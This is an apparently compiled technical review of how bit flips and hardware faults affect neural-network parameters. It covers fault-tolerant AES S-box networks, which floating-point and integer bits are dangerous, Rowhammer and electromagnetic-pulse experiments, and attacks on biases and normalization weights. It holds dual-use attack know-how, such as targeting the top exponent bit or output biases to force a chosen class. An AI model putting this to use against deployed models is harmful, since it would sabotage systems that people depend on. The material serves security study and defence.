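According to the formulas for a network with binary inputs, an error in a first-layer weight acts like an error in the hidden bias for half the bytes and has no effect for the other half. If the errors are the same size, a first-layer weight should therefore cause about half as many wrong outputs as a hidden bias. In the count, it caused nearly 90% as many. Perhaps the weights had a wider range than the biases, or 21 errors are too few to show the pattern.

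### How many second-layer weights are vulnerable

Alam and colleagues describe most first-layer weights as entirely resistant to faults and almost all second-layer weights as having some harmful fault. The counts support the first claim but rule out the second. Each wrong output came from a fault in a single parameter, so 6,810 wrong outputs can involve at most 6,810 of the 32,768 second-layer weights, or 21%. At least 79% therefore tolerated every faulty value on every input. The paper bases its description on a three-dimensional plot of all these weights, where scattered spikes might easily look like a solid block.

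The true share of vulnerable weights is probably well below 21%, because a weight with one harmful value will often have several, and all of them count toward the 6,810. For example, if raising a weight by 10 changes the network's prediction for some input, raising it by 11 does too.

The poster's plots give a rough idea of how concentrated the damage was. They show the fault rate of each weight, on scales that run to about 0.5% for the first layer and 0.25% for the second. If a weight had about 30 faulty values, a 0.5% rate in the first layer would mean nearly 40 wrong outputs, more than a quarter of that layer's total, and a 0.25% rate in the second layer would mean 19. These estimates use the tops of the scales rather than measured rates, but they suggest that a few weights caused a large part of the harm.

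For most second-layer weights, upward errors can also cause harm on far more inputs than downward ones. A downward error can cause harm only when it lowers the winning output's score, and each output wins on just one input. An upward error can raise a losing output's score on any of the other 255 inputs for which the hidden neuron is active.

### How small the faults were

The severity of a test that tries "every possible value" depends on how many values are possible. Dividing the 264,011,776 cases by 256 inputs gives 1,031,296 combinations of a parameter and a faulty value, or about 30 faulty values for each of the 34,176 parameters. An int8 weight would have 255 faulty values, and an int32 bias would have more than four billion.

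The average mostly reflects the second-layer weights, which are 96% of the parameters. These weights can't have averaged more than 31.5 faulty values each, because at 31.5 they would account for all the combinations. If they had 31 each, as 5-bit integers would, the other parameters averaged 11, and if they had 30, the others averaged 34. Lowering the second-layer figure by one therefore about triples the estimate for the other parameters.

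The total still limits how many faulty values the output biases could have. Even if every other parameter had only one, the output biases could have at most 3,896 each, so their range was far smaller than that of the 32-bit format that quantized networks commonly use for biases.

This probably explains why no fault in an output bias caused a wrong output. At the rates of the other three kinds, the 256 output biases would have caused between 37 and 53 wrong outputs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. An error of 30 in an output bias moves one score by only 30, whereas the same error in a second-layer weight moves it by 600 if the hidden value is 20. The output biases could therefore be harmless only because the allowed errors were smaller than the margins. A large enough increase in one output bias would make its neuron win on all 256 inputs and give 255 wrong answers, more than a single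 faulty second-layer weight can cause.

In the hardware version of the network, the output layer uses multipliers that accept 20-bit numbers. If the memory also stores second-layer weights in 20-bit words, a fault could give a weight any of about a million values, and the count covers only a tiny fraction of them. The paper doesn't specify the width of the stored weights, so the results apply to a device whose memory words can hold only the range of values simulated.

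### Precision and width

To see how much these results depend on design choices, Alam and colleagues trained five networks with five different key bytes and varied two settings. One was precision, the number of fractional bits they kept when converting the parameters to integers. As precision rose, the fault rate (the share of cases with a wrong output) fell for first-layer weights but rose for second-layer weights and hidden biases. They chose one bit because it gave the lowest overall fault rate, which depends mostly on the second layer because that layer has many more weights.

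The paper does not explain the opposite trends. With extra precision, the parameters are rounded less, which changes the margins, and one integer step represents a different size of error. The number of faulty values may also change. An experiment that held the size of the errors fixed could separate these effects.

The other setting was the number of hidden neurons. For all three plotted kinds, wider networks had lower fault rates. A network with eight hidden neurons and ordinary training had a rate of 0.16%, about 60 times that of the network with 128.

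The wider network appears to produce fewer wrong outputs in total, so its lower percentage doesn't seem to come mainly from extra parameters adding harmless cases. If each of the small network's 2,376 parameters had about 30 faulty values, a rate of 0.16% would mean roughly 29,000 wrong outputs. The wider network has 6,978, despite having more than fourteen times as many parameters. A likely reason for the small network's higher rate is that eight neurons leave little room to keep 256 classes apart, so each margin is narrow and depends heavily on every neuron.

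### Training for tolerance

The authors then trained the 128-neuron network again with L2 regularization, which discourages large parameter values by adding the sum of their squares to the quantity that training minimizes. They tried several models to find one that met their tolerance conditions. The best had 32 wrong outputs in the same number of cases, about one in 8.25 million and 218 times fewer than before. All 32 came from faults in second-layer weights, so at most 32 of those 32,768 weights had a harmful fault, and every first-layer weight and every bias was fully tolerant within the range tested.

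Shrinking all of a network's parameters evenly makes it more fragile if the errors stay the same size. For example, halving all the weights and hidden biases and dividing the output biases by four halves each hidden value and reduces each score to a quarter, so the predictions stay the same. The largest harmless error in a second-layer weight is the margin divided by the hidden value. Since the margin also falls to a quarter while the hidden value halves, that error limit halves.

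L2 regularization probably helps because it favors many small weights over a few large ones. One weight of 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten weights of 1 add only 10 in total. A margin that depends on many neurons is less affected by an error in any one of them. Alam and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also selected the best of several models, so a designer shouldn't expect a 218-fold improvement from a single training run.

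They also argue that the retrained network is harder to attack because so few sensitive weights remain to be found, and that the designer can protect those few. The first argument is weaker than the second, because anyone with the parameters of a network this small could repeat the exhaustive search.

For this particular network, though, such an attacker would not need faults, because running the network on one input and looking up the output in the inverse S-box reveals $k$. An attacker who does need faults presumably can't read the parameters and has to inject faults more or less blindly, so the average rate is a better guide here than it would be for an image classifier. If every case in the count were equally likely, that attacker would need about 37,800 attempts on average to get a wrong byte from the original network and more than eight million from the retrained one. Real faults are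 not equally likely, because some values are easier to produce than others.

### The circuit and its cost

Alam and colleagues also built the network on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and used clock glitches to inject faults at different moments of the computation. They report that the outcome was consistent with the simulations, but they don't say how many glitches they injected or how many outputs were wrong. This agreement is weak evidence because, at a rate of one in eight million, even several thousand faults would most likely cause no error. A clock glitch also tends to disturb the computation rather than replace one stored weight with a chosen value.

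The overhead of fault tolerance is easier to assess because the measurements cover several designs on the same chip. All the designs except the smallest used constrained training.

| Hidden neurons | Fault rate | Time for one byte |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 0.16% | 8.88 µs |
| 32 | 0.04% | 171 µs |
| 64 | 0.0027% | 349 µs |
| 128 | 0.000012% | 753 µs |

With constrained training, 64 neurons had about the same fault rate as 128 without it, so better training can replace a good deal of hardware. The last design is still almost 200,000 times slower than a conventional S-box circuit, which takes 3.85 nanoseconds. An AES encryption with the shortest key needs 160 S-box lookups, which would take the network about 0.12 seconds one after another.

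The paper lists the conventional circuit with a fault rate of 100%, which exaggerates the networks' advantage. The same kind of count can be applied to a table of 256 stored bytes by trying every wrong value of every entry on every input. A wrong entry matters only for the one input that uses it, so the fault rate is 1 in 256, or 0.39%. The rate is 100% only for a fault that hits the entry in use. By the full count, the eight-neuron network is little more than twice as tolerant as the table, while the 128-neuron network with ordinary training is about 150 times as tolerant.

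### Beyond one S-box

The journal version, *Neural network-based inherently fault-tolerant hardware cryptographic primitives without explicit redundancy checks* (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2021), adds a second task, the S-box of the cipher PRESENT, which maps four bits to four bits. It reports that constrained training brings the tolerance of such networks "close to 100%". It also explains more clearly why a neural network is useful here. The usual defence computes a value more than once and compares the results, but an attacker who chooses the faults carefully can defeat it. A network that tolerates faults by construction doesn't need the repeated computation.

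PRESENT's S-box is an even smaller problem than that of AES, with only 16 possible inputs, so the extra task does little to show whether the pattern holds for networks that process images or text. Those networks receive inputs that were not in their training data, some of them close to the border between two classes, where a small error is enough to change the prediction. Their architecture also matters, since Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) found that fault tolerance varied vastly between the architectures they compared using a tool called FKeras.

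The count also excludes faults in two parameters at once. Two errors that are each slightly too small to close a margin can close it together, so even the biases that passed every test might contribute to a wrong output when a second parameter is also faulty.

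## Which bits of a stored number matter

Each parameter of the one-byte network had about 30 possible faulty values on average, so most errors were small. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has more than four billion, some as large as $10^{38}$. In FP32, the size of the error $\delta$ depends almost entirely on which bit flips.

### Flipping one bit of a floating-point number

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the number 0.15625 ($1.25 \times 2^{-3}$) as an example. FP32 stores the exponent −3 as 124, or 01111100 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it changes the stored exponent to 252 and the number to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, about $5 \times 10^{37}$. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.15625 adds about 0.000000015.

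| Flipped bit | Direction | 0.15625 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.15625 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Fifth exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 0.00061 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.3125 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.21875 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.156250015 |

(Hong and colleagues flip the 16th mantissa bit instead and print the result as 0.15625828. Counting from the low end, the arithmetic gives 0.15673828, which is still a change of only 0.3%.)

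Flipping an exponent bit worth $2^p$ multiplies or divides the number by $2^{2^p}$. From the lowest bit to the highest, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on up to $2^{128}$, each the square of the one before. Flipping mantissa bits has a milder effect. *RangeGuard* (2026) calculates this effect for BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, like FP32, but only seven mantissa bits. Flipping all seven at once changes the number by less than its own size.

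For a typical weight, only the top exponent bit is really dangerous. Most trained weights lie between −2 and 2, and unless they are tiny (below about 0.00003 in size), their exponent field begins with 0111. Flipping any of those three ones to zero shrinks the weight. Flipping any of the last four exponent bits leaves 0111 at the front, so the weight stays below 2 in size. Flipping the top bit turns a weight of zero into 2, and it fills the exponent field of a weight between 1 and 2 with ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number").

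FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 65,536 rather than by $2^{128}$, as in FP32. A weight of 0.15625 would become 10,240, which is still far too large for a network to tolerate. In the GPUHammer experiments of Lin and colleagues, the Rowhammer flips that ruined classifiers hit this bit. Two other flips hit mantissa bits of FP16 weights and made almost no difference. None of the available flips lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, so the damage to FP32 models was limited.

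Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, looked for the bit position at which flips begin to matter. They tested 16 models, mostly with faults in computed values rather than stored weights, and flipped one bit position at a time in every value they targeted. In the most sensitive models, which generate images from text, flips were harmless in the lowest 6 of the 10 mantissa bits in FP16, 4 of 7 in BF16 and 15 of 23 in FP32. The language model Llama-3 8B tolerated flips in the lowest 9, 7 and 23 mantissa bits, respectively. Damage can grow abruptly beyond the harmless bits. With faults in 1% of the FP16 values, moving the flip up one position raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.0 to 98.6.

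### Single flips in nineteen image classifiers

Hong and colleagues measured how often flipping a single bit substantially reduces a network's accuracy. They tested 19 image classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could cut accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms, for example from 80% to below 72%.

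The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight networks that classify digits. Doing the same for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days, so they limited the tests on the larger networks. On CIFAR10, they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. On ImageNet, they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters. Skipping bits can cause vulnerable parameters to be missed but not overcounted, so the figures for the large networks are probably slightly low.

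In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40 and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. The damage was often close to total: for three of the ImageNet classifiers, the share hardly changed when Hong and colleagues raised the threshold from a 10% loss to an 80% loss. Nearly every vulnerable parameter had just one dangerous bit. In LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, they found 28,902 damaging flips in 28,879 vulnerable parameters.

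An attacker who can't choose which bit to flip therefore has much worse odds than 40 to 51%. In VGG16, 42.1% of the parameters were vulnerable, but only one of the 32 bits in each matters, so a random flip does serious damage about 1.3% of the time. Repeated attempts make up for this. Hong and colleagues simulated an untargeted Rowhammer attack on VGG16, using recorded flips from 12 memory setups and up to 300 attempts per run. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs per setup damaged the network, ranging from one run in the setup with the fewest flips to 24 in the setup with the most. The program crashed in only six of the 300 total runs.

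In tests on networks built by retraining the last layers of a public model, all the vulnerable parameters in the unchanged layers remained vulnerable, as did more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker could therefore look for targets in the public model.

### Direction and sign

Hong and colleagues found that every damaging bit flip in five networks turned a 0 into a 1, including all 1,185,964 in their CIFAR10 version of AlexNet. Turning an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, which is much like deleting it, and a network usually survives the loss of one weight.

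The direction of a bit flip matters because some hardware attacks work in only one direction. Dumont and colleagues' laser faults could turn a 0 into a 1, the harmful direction for floating-point weights, but could not turn a 1 into a 0. Mubarik and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for permanent faults in computed values. An FP16 exponent bit stuck at 1 in 5% of the values raised a language model's perplexity 30-fold, while the same bit stuck at 0 did no noticeable harm.

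Flipping the sign bit changes a weight by twice its magnitude, so a weight between -1 and 1 changes by less than 2. Hong and colleagues found no single sign flip that did serious damage. However, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that carefully chosen sign flips can be very destructive, while random ones do little damage.

The sign still matters when an exponent bit flips, because the faulty weight keeps it. A weight of 0.1 becomes $3.4 \times 10^{37}$, and a weight of −0.1 becomes $-3.4 \times 10^{37}$. In a ReLU network, the inputs to most layers are zero or positive because they come from an earlier ReLU. A huge positive weight therefore produces a huge positive sum, which the next ReLU passes on, while a huge negative weight produces a negative sum, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the fault only switches the neuron off. If roughly half of the weights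 are positive, this explains why roughly half of all weights are vulnerable.

Hong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing ReLU with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small learned slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.1, for example, $-10^{37}$ becomes $-10^{36}$, which is still far larger in magnitude than anything else in the next sum. The share of vulnerable parameters in the digit classifier rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

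Negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers of LeNet-5. Hong and colleagues suggest that first-layer weights are vulnerable because changing one is like corrupting the image itself. Another possible reason is that many programs shift pixel values so that dark pixels become negative, and a negative weight times a negative pixel adds a positive value to the sum. No ReLU follows the last layer, so a huge negative weight there keeps the network from predicting one class whenever the hidden neuron connected by that weight is active. With ten classes, losing one lowers accuracy by about a tenth, which is right at the threshold for calling a parameter vulnerable. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it would lower accuracy by about a thousandth, so fewer negative weights in the last layer should count as vulnerable.

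Keeping the weights small during training with two common techniques, dropout and batch normalization, reduced the vulnerable share by at most 6.3 percentage points. This small effect isn't surprising, because a top-bit flip turns even a weight of 0.001 into $3 \times 10^{35}$.

Batch normalization also adds a stored mean and variance for each channel of a layer, which it uses to rescale the channel's values. Faults in these parameters did negligible damage. This makes sense for the variance, because the network divides by its square root, so a huge variance only flattens one channel to a constant. The result for the mean is harder to explain. The network subtracts the mean, so a huge negative mean should make a channel's values large and positive, and ReLU would not stop them.

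### Integer weights

An int8 weight with a scale factor of 0.02 rounds 0.15625 to 0.16, stored as the integer 8. In the usual signed format, the top bit is worth −128, so flipping it turns 8 into −120 and the weight into −2.4. No single flip can change the weight by more than 128 steps, or 2.56, and flipping the lowest bit changes it by only 0.02. The direction of the flip matters much less than in floating point, because flipping the top bit always moves the weight by 128 steps, down if the bit was 0 and up if it was 1.

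This limit greatly reduced vulnerability in the experiments of Hong and colleagues. In the ordinary floating-point version of LeNet-5, 49% of the parameters were vulnerable. In an 8-bit version, none of the 62,600 parameters was. In a version that restricted most weights to −1 and 1, 623 parameters (1.0%) were vulnerable, most of them in the first and last layers. The paper's introduction gives a range of 1 to 2% for low-precision networks.

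ResNet-18's 8-bit weights help explain why a hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than 1% in the experiment by Rakin and colleagues. If each flip had a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage, as in the floating-point VGG16, a hundred flips would include at least one harmful flip almost three-quarters of the time.

Bacellar and colleagues also compared formats under random bit flips. Floating-point networks fell to random-guess accuracy when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. Networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about one in 1,000. From this and from their theory, they conclude that fewer bits make a network more resilient. For a $B$-bit integer weight and a small flip probability $p$, the expected squared error is about

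$$p\,\frac{4^B-1}{3},$$

with three quarters of it due to the top bit.

However, the formula measures the error in integer steps, and the steps usually get larger as the number of bits falls. Designers often choose the scale factor so that the largest weight, $M$, just fits. Flipping the top bit then changes an int8 weight by $\tfrac{128}{127}M$ and a 4-bit weight by $\tfrac{8}{7}M$. In real units, the expected squared error is about $1.35\,pM^2$ for int8 and $1.73\,pM^2$ for four bits. Moving from floating point to int8 removes the enormous errors, but going down to four bits does not reduce the expected squared error any further.

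*LEAN* (2026) reports that at about three bits per weight, flipping the sign bit can shift nearly any weight by as much as its whole size. Error correction covering only the most damaging 1% of weights was no longer enough, and accuracy fell to chance within 100 flips.

A bounded error in a weight can still become a large error in the output, because the network multiplies it by the weight's input. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports tests that flipped random bits in the int8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Most runs stayed near the normal perplexity, but five went above 100 and the worst reached 6,442. The faults that caused representative failures were in weights that multiply the same input. That input reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip has about 30 times the effect there.

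The int8 limit also depends on the scale factor being correct. Many int8 formats store a second shared number, the zero-point, which the hardware subtracts from every weight before scaling it. As Bacellar and colleagues point out, an error in either number changes a whole layer at once, and a floating-point scale factor has exponent bits of its own. Random faults seldom hit these shared numbers because they take up so little memory. In a layer with 10,000 int8 weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale factor, they account for only about one stored bit in 2,000. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can target them directly. The int8 limit doesn't apply to biases, since they usually have 32 bits.

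### Why width helped in one network and not in others

Increasing the hidden layer from 8 neurons to 128 cut the fault rate about 60-fold in the integer network that computed one step of AES. Hong and colleagues saw no such benefit from wider networks. The share of vulnerable parameters stayed at about 50% when they doubled the width of their digit classifier, and it was 46.8% and 46.7% in two CIFAR10 classifiers, one twice as wide as the other.

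The results differ because the errors differ in size. A wider network can spread each decision over more neurons, which makes an error of 30 integer steps less likely to overcome the decision's margin. An error of $10^{37}$ overcomes any margin, however many neurons contributed to it, so the share of vulnerable weights then depends mainly on how many weights are positive, which width has little effect on.

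The number of vulnerable parameters grows with width, from 10,972 to 42,812 in the digit classifiers. This matters when every bit has the same chance of flipping, as in the tests of Bacellar and colleagues. With one bit in 100,000 wrong, an FP32 digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. They attribute the difference to errors that share a direction and add up over a neuron's many inputs. The number of dangerous flips may be a simpler explanation. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the wide network has about 813,000 weights and should get about eight flips in top exponent bits. The narrow one has about 51,000 weights and should average one such flip every two trials.

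### Electromagnetic pulses on a memory chip

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, used physical faults to compare the formats. They copied 4 MB of a classifier's weights at a time onto a memory chip, fired one 300-volt pulse from a coil just above it, and read the data back. They then ran the network with the damaged weights on a graphics card. They tested 352 damaged versions of four ImageNet classifiers.

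One pulse changed about 6.0% of the bits in FP32 data, 6.1% in FP16, 7.5% in int8 and 6.2% in 4-bit integers (int4), or at least two million bits in each case. Since the proportions are similar, differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how each format responds to wrong bits.

The table shows the accuracy after a pulse hit a block of weights at the front, middle or back of the network. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

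| Network and format | No fault | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, int8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, int4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, int8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, int4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |

Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing in all the floating-point ResNets, wherever the pulse hit. The only floating-point case that survived was VGG-11 in FP16 when hit at the back, where the final block is only 1.4 MB. Integer networks did much better when hit at the back, as did integer VGG-11 when hit in the middle, but no format withstood a pulse at the front.

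The damaged weights show why floating point failed. In one block of ResNet-18, the FP32 weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about $-3.4 \times 10^{38}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{38}$ after it. A single NaN turns every sum that includes it into NaN, and on average 1.27% of the FP32 weights in a block became NaN, compared with 0.10% in FP16. The difference may come from the chip's particular error pattern, since bytes with seven or eight ones made up 2.9% of the FP32 data and 1.0% of the FP16 data. Breier and colleagues attribute it to FP16's shorter exponent field, but that seems less likely, because a NaN needs an exponent of all ones and five bits are easier to fill with ones than eight.

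If anything, the comparison is biased against the integer formats. A 4 MB block holds four times as many int8 weights as FP32 weights, so each pulse damaged a larger part of the int8 network. Each pulse also hit twice as many int4 weights as int8 weights, so int4's lower scores don't prove that it is more vulnerable than int8.

But the error pattern may have favoured int8. After the pulse, 7.1% of the int8 bytes were 0xFE or 0xFF, the two values whose first seven bits are all ones. In the signed format that Breier and colleagues used, these bytes mean −2 and −1, which are close to zero, although they describe 0xFF as the largest possible weight. Some of these bytes may have been undamaged, since −1 and −2 are common weights. A chip whose faults tended to produce 0x7F or 0x80, which mean 127 and −128, would be a harder test for int8.

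## Why biases are harmless in some networks and the weakest point in others

Alam and colleagues tried every allowed value of every output bias in their one-byte network, and none produced a wrong output. But the single bias attack, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017, can force a classifier to choose a class picked in advance. It changes only one bias, most simply that class's output bias. The results differ because the possible faults differ in size. An output bias is harmless if a fault can't change its stored value by more than the margin, but a single larger change may decide the answer for every input.

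### Forcing a class with one bias

Suppose an attacker wants the network to choose class $t$. On input $x$, that class trails the winner by a gap of

$$g_t(x) = \max_k y_k(x) - y_t(x).$$

Raising the output bias of class $t$ by $\delta$ makes the network predict $t$ on exactly the inputs where it already did or where $g_t(x) < \delta$. A small increase adds only the inputs on which $t$ narrowly trailed. An increase larger than the largest gap makes the network predict $t$ for every input, and accuracy falls to the share of inputs that belong to $t$, which is 10% in a balanced test with ten classes. The method is imprecise for changing the answer to one particular image, because it also changes the answer to every other input on which $t$ trails by a smaller gap.

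According to a review by Dumont and colleagues, the bias attack in a 2017 paper alters one parameter, while the gradient-based attack in the same paper alters about a thousand weights. The simulations used classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and the bias attack's effect on accuracy depended on which layer was attacked.

An attacker can also alter the bias of a hidden neuron. According to the review, this works only in networks with ReLU and takes a severe change to the bias. For example, suppose class $t$ trails the winner by 5, and the hidden neuron's weight to $t$ is only 0.1 larger than its weight to the winner. The neuron's output then has to rise by 50, which is possible with ReLU but not with a sigmoid. A sigmoid neuron could still narrow the gap by up to 0.1, enough to change the result for an input where $t$ trails by less than that, so the review's claim is slightly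 too strong. With a large increase, the attacker can force only the class that has the largest weight from that neuron.

Dumont and colleagues also report an objection by Rakin and colleagues that the 2017 attacks assumed floating-point parameters, which a fault can change enormously, while embedded devices mostly use 8-bit parameters. This is a good objection to the attack on weights, but it is weaker for biases because most 8-bit networks don't store their biases in 8 bits.

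### Six output biases in a driving network

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied accidental bit flips like those radiation causes. Their network assigns each pixel of a driving scene to one of six classes, including road, vegetation and sky. They divided its 31 million parameters into 100 groups, made 1,550 single flips in each group, and counted how many pixels changed class in ten test images.

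The last layer computes six scores for each pixel from 32 hidden values, much like the output layer of a network with one hidden layer. All six output biases have a magnitude below 1, while the scores range from −6.8 to 11.8. Raising or lowering one class's score by about 18.6 is therefore enough to make that class win or lose at every pixel.

A sign flip changes the largest of these biases by 1.7 and the other five by less than 0.7, so it rarely changes the predicted class. Flipping bit 30 (counting from 0), the top exponent bit, makes a positive bias so large that the network always predicts its class, and a negative bias so low that the network never does.

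The damage then depends only on how common the class was.

| Class | Output bias | Share of pixels before the fault | After flipping bit 30 | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8494 | 0% | Never predicted | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3171 | 44.91% | Always predicted | 55.09% |
| 2 | −0.0275 | 4.41% | Never predicted | 4.41% |
| 3 | 0.0394 | 26.95% | Always predicted | 73.05% |
| 4 | −0.1706 | 7.47% | Never predicted | 7.47% |
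| 5 | 0.1090 | 16.27% | Always predicted | 83.73% |

If each bias is equally likely to be hit, the expected error rate is the average of the last column:

$$\frac{0 + 55.09 + 4.41 + 73.05 + 7.47 + 83.73}{6} = 37.29\% .$$

(The general formula in the paper uses the class's share for every term, which is right only for negative biases. The numbers the authors put into it are correct.)

The experiment gave 34%. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, since the flips didn't fall equally on the six biases. That is plausible, because 1,550 flips spread evenly over the 12 bit positions tested would put only about 130 on bit 30, and the standard error of the average would be about 3 percentage points.

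The average combines very different results for positive and negative biases. A flip in one of the three positive biases changes about 71% of the pixels on average, while a flip in one of the negative ones changes only 4%. The sign also matters in the hidden layers, because ReLU masks most errors that make a negative bias more negative. The error rate from flips in bit 30 roughly followed each layer's share of positive biases, which ranged from 9% to 94% in the tabulated layers.

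Smaller changes to a bias can also matter if some margins are narrow. A second version of the network had 99% fewer parameters but almost the same output biases, and flipping bit 25 also caused misclassifications there. For class 5, this flip raises the bias from about 0.11 to 1.7, which is far too little to make the class win on every input but enough on inputs where it was already close to winning.

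### Why quantized networks keep 32-bit biases

The hardware can add an int32 bias to the neuron's 32-bit running sum without converting it first. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) gives two more reasons for storing biases in 32 bits. Biases are so few that the extra bits take up little memory. Rounding a bias more coarsely would also shift the neuron's sum by the same amount on every input, whereas rounding errors in the neuron's many weights partly cancel.

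With an int32 bias, the size of the error depends only on the position of the flipped bit. If the scale is $s$, flipping bit $k$ changes the bias by

$$\pm\, s \times 2^k ,$$

whatever value it holds. (The stored bit determines whether the change is up or down.) In floating point, the error also depends on the stored value.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeated their tests on a version of the driving network with int8 weights and int32 biases. Flips in the weights had little effect except in the first layer, while flips in the biases did far more damage. The six output biases became integers between −25,983 and 2,355. Comparing these with the floating-point values shows that one integer step equals roughly 0.00013 for five of the six biases. The exception is class 0, which the network never predicts. The table uses that step to calculate how far each flip moves a score, and its last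 column gives the paper's findings for biases across the network.

| Flipped bit | Change in the score | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | None |
| 12 | 0.5 | Very few |
| 17 | 17 | Many |
| 30 | 140,000 | About as many as for bit 17 |

A flip in bit 17 already moves a score by nearly the whole range of 18.6, so the much larger change from bit 30 can do little more harm. Flipping any of bits 17 to 30 again makes a positive bias much larger and a negative one much lower. The earlier calculation predicts an error rate of 37.06%, and the experiment gave 37.64%.

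The prediction fails for bit 31, the sign bit. Flipping it should make positive biases very negative and negative ones very positive, which reverses the outcomes and gives an expected error rate of 62.94%. The experiment gave 88%, and 93% in the smaller network. The paper again attributes the difference to the uneven spread of flips over the six biases. But even with only about 48 flips for this bit, chance would rarely shift the average by more than 10 points, and both results exceed the prediction by at least 25.

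Overflow may be a better explanation. Flipping bit 31 changes the bias by $2^{31}$, and a 32-bit sum that goes past its limit usually wraps around to the other end of the range. The flip would therefore turn a positive class score into a huge negative one and a negative score into a huge positive one, regardless of the bias's original sign. Almost every pixel's label would change, except where the affected class had a positive score but lost anyway.

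Quantization makes the weights in this network safer, but not the output biases, because an int32 bias has many more dangerous bits than a floating-point one. If we use the error rates above and ignore the bits that do little damage, a random bit flip in one of the six output biases would change, on average, about 1% of the pixels in the floating-point network and about 19% in the quantized one.

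But a wide range does not make every bias vulnerable. In the deepest layers of the quantized network, some biases are so large that they use nearly all 32 bits, yet no bit flip in them changed the output, not even in bit 31. The weights that come after these biases are close to zero, so the errors never reach the scores.

### Bias flips and weight flips compared

Abumandour and colleagues compared biases with weights in six quantized networks, five that classify images and one that recognises spoken commands. They flipped one random bit in a tensor, measured the squared change in the output scores, and averaged it over 200 trials. The average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median weight tensor, depending on the network. Their attack, CoarseHammer, is based on this comparison and targets the high-precision tensors, the small groups of parameters that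 a quantized model stores with more bits than the rest.

Squaring exaggerates the contrast, since the errors themselves are only about 8 to 110 times as large. The averages also mostly reflect flips in the highest bits, because the squared error quadruples with each step up in bit position. Still, in ResNet18, which classified 95.9% of the test images correctly, the median accuracy loss from one random flip was 75 percentage points in a high-precision tensor and zero in an int8 tensor. More than half of the flips in the high-precision tensors must therefore have been destructive, not just a few extreme ones.

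Errors in high-precision tensors also spread further. In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an int8 tensor. A convolutional network adds the same bias at every position in a channel, so a large error in the bias pushes the whole channel to the top or bottom of the int8 range on every input. An error in an int8 weight is much smaller and has no effect wherever the weight's input is zero.

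Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in their 8-bit digit classifier, probably because its biases also had 8 bits. Reducing the weights from 8 bits to 6 or 4 does not make 32-bit biases safer. Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in the high-precision tensors of two image classifiers with weights reduced this way, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in at least 94.6% of runs.

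### Normalization weights

In language models, the normalization weights are the closest counterpart to these biases. Before most of its large computations, the model rescales its internal values to a standard overall size and multiplies each channel by a stored weight. An error in one of these weights reaches every neuron that takes input from that channel, while an error in an ordinary weight directly affects only one neuron. The official compressed files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 keep the normalization weights in floating point, even though most other weights are integers.

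In four language models, Abumandour and colleagues found that flips in the high-precision tensors raised perplexity much more than flips in the quantized weights. Language models took more flips to ruin than an image classifier, which they attribute to flips in the mantissa bits of floating-point numbers being harmless. With up to 64 random flips confined to the high-precision tensors, each language model fell to random-guess accuracy on a multiple-choice test in at least 81.5% of runs. The image and audio networks fell to random-guess accuracy in at least 89.8% of runs with up to 32 flips.

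Those figures are roughly what one would expect if each 32-bit normalization weight had a single dangerous bit, since 64 random flips would then hit at least one dangerous bit in 87% of runs.

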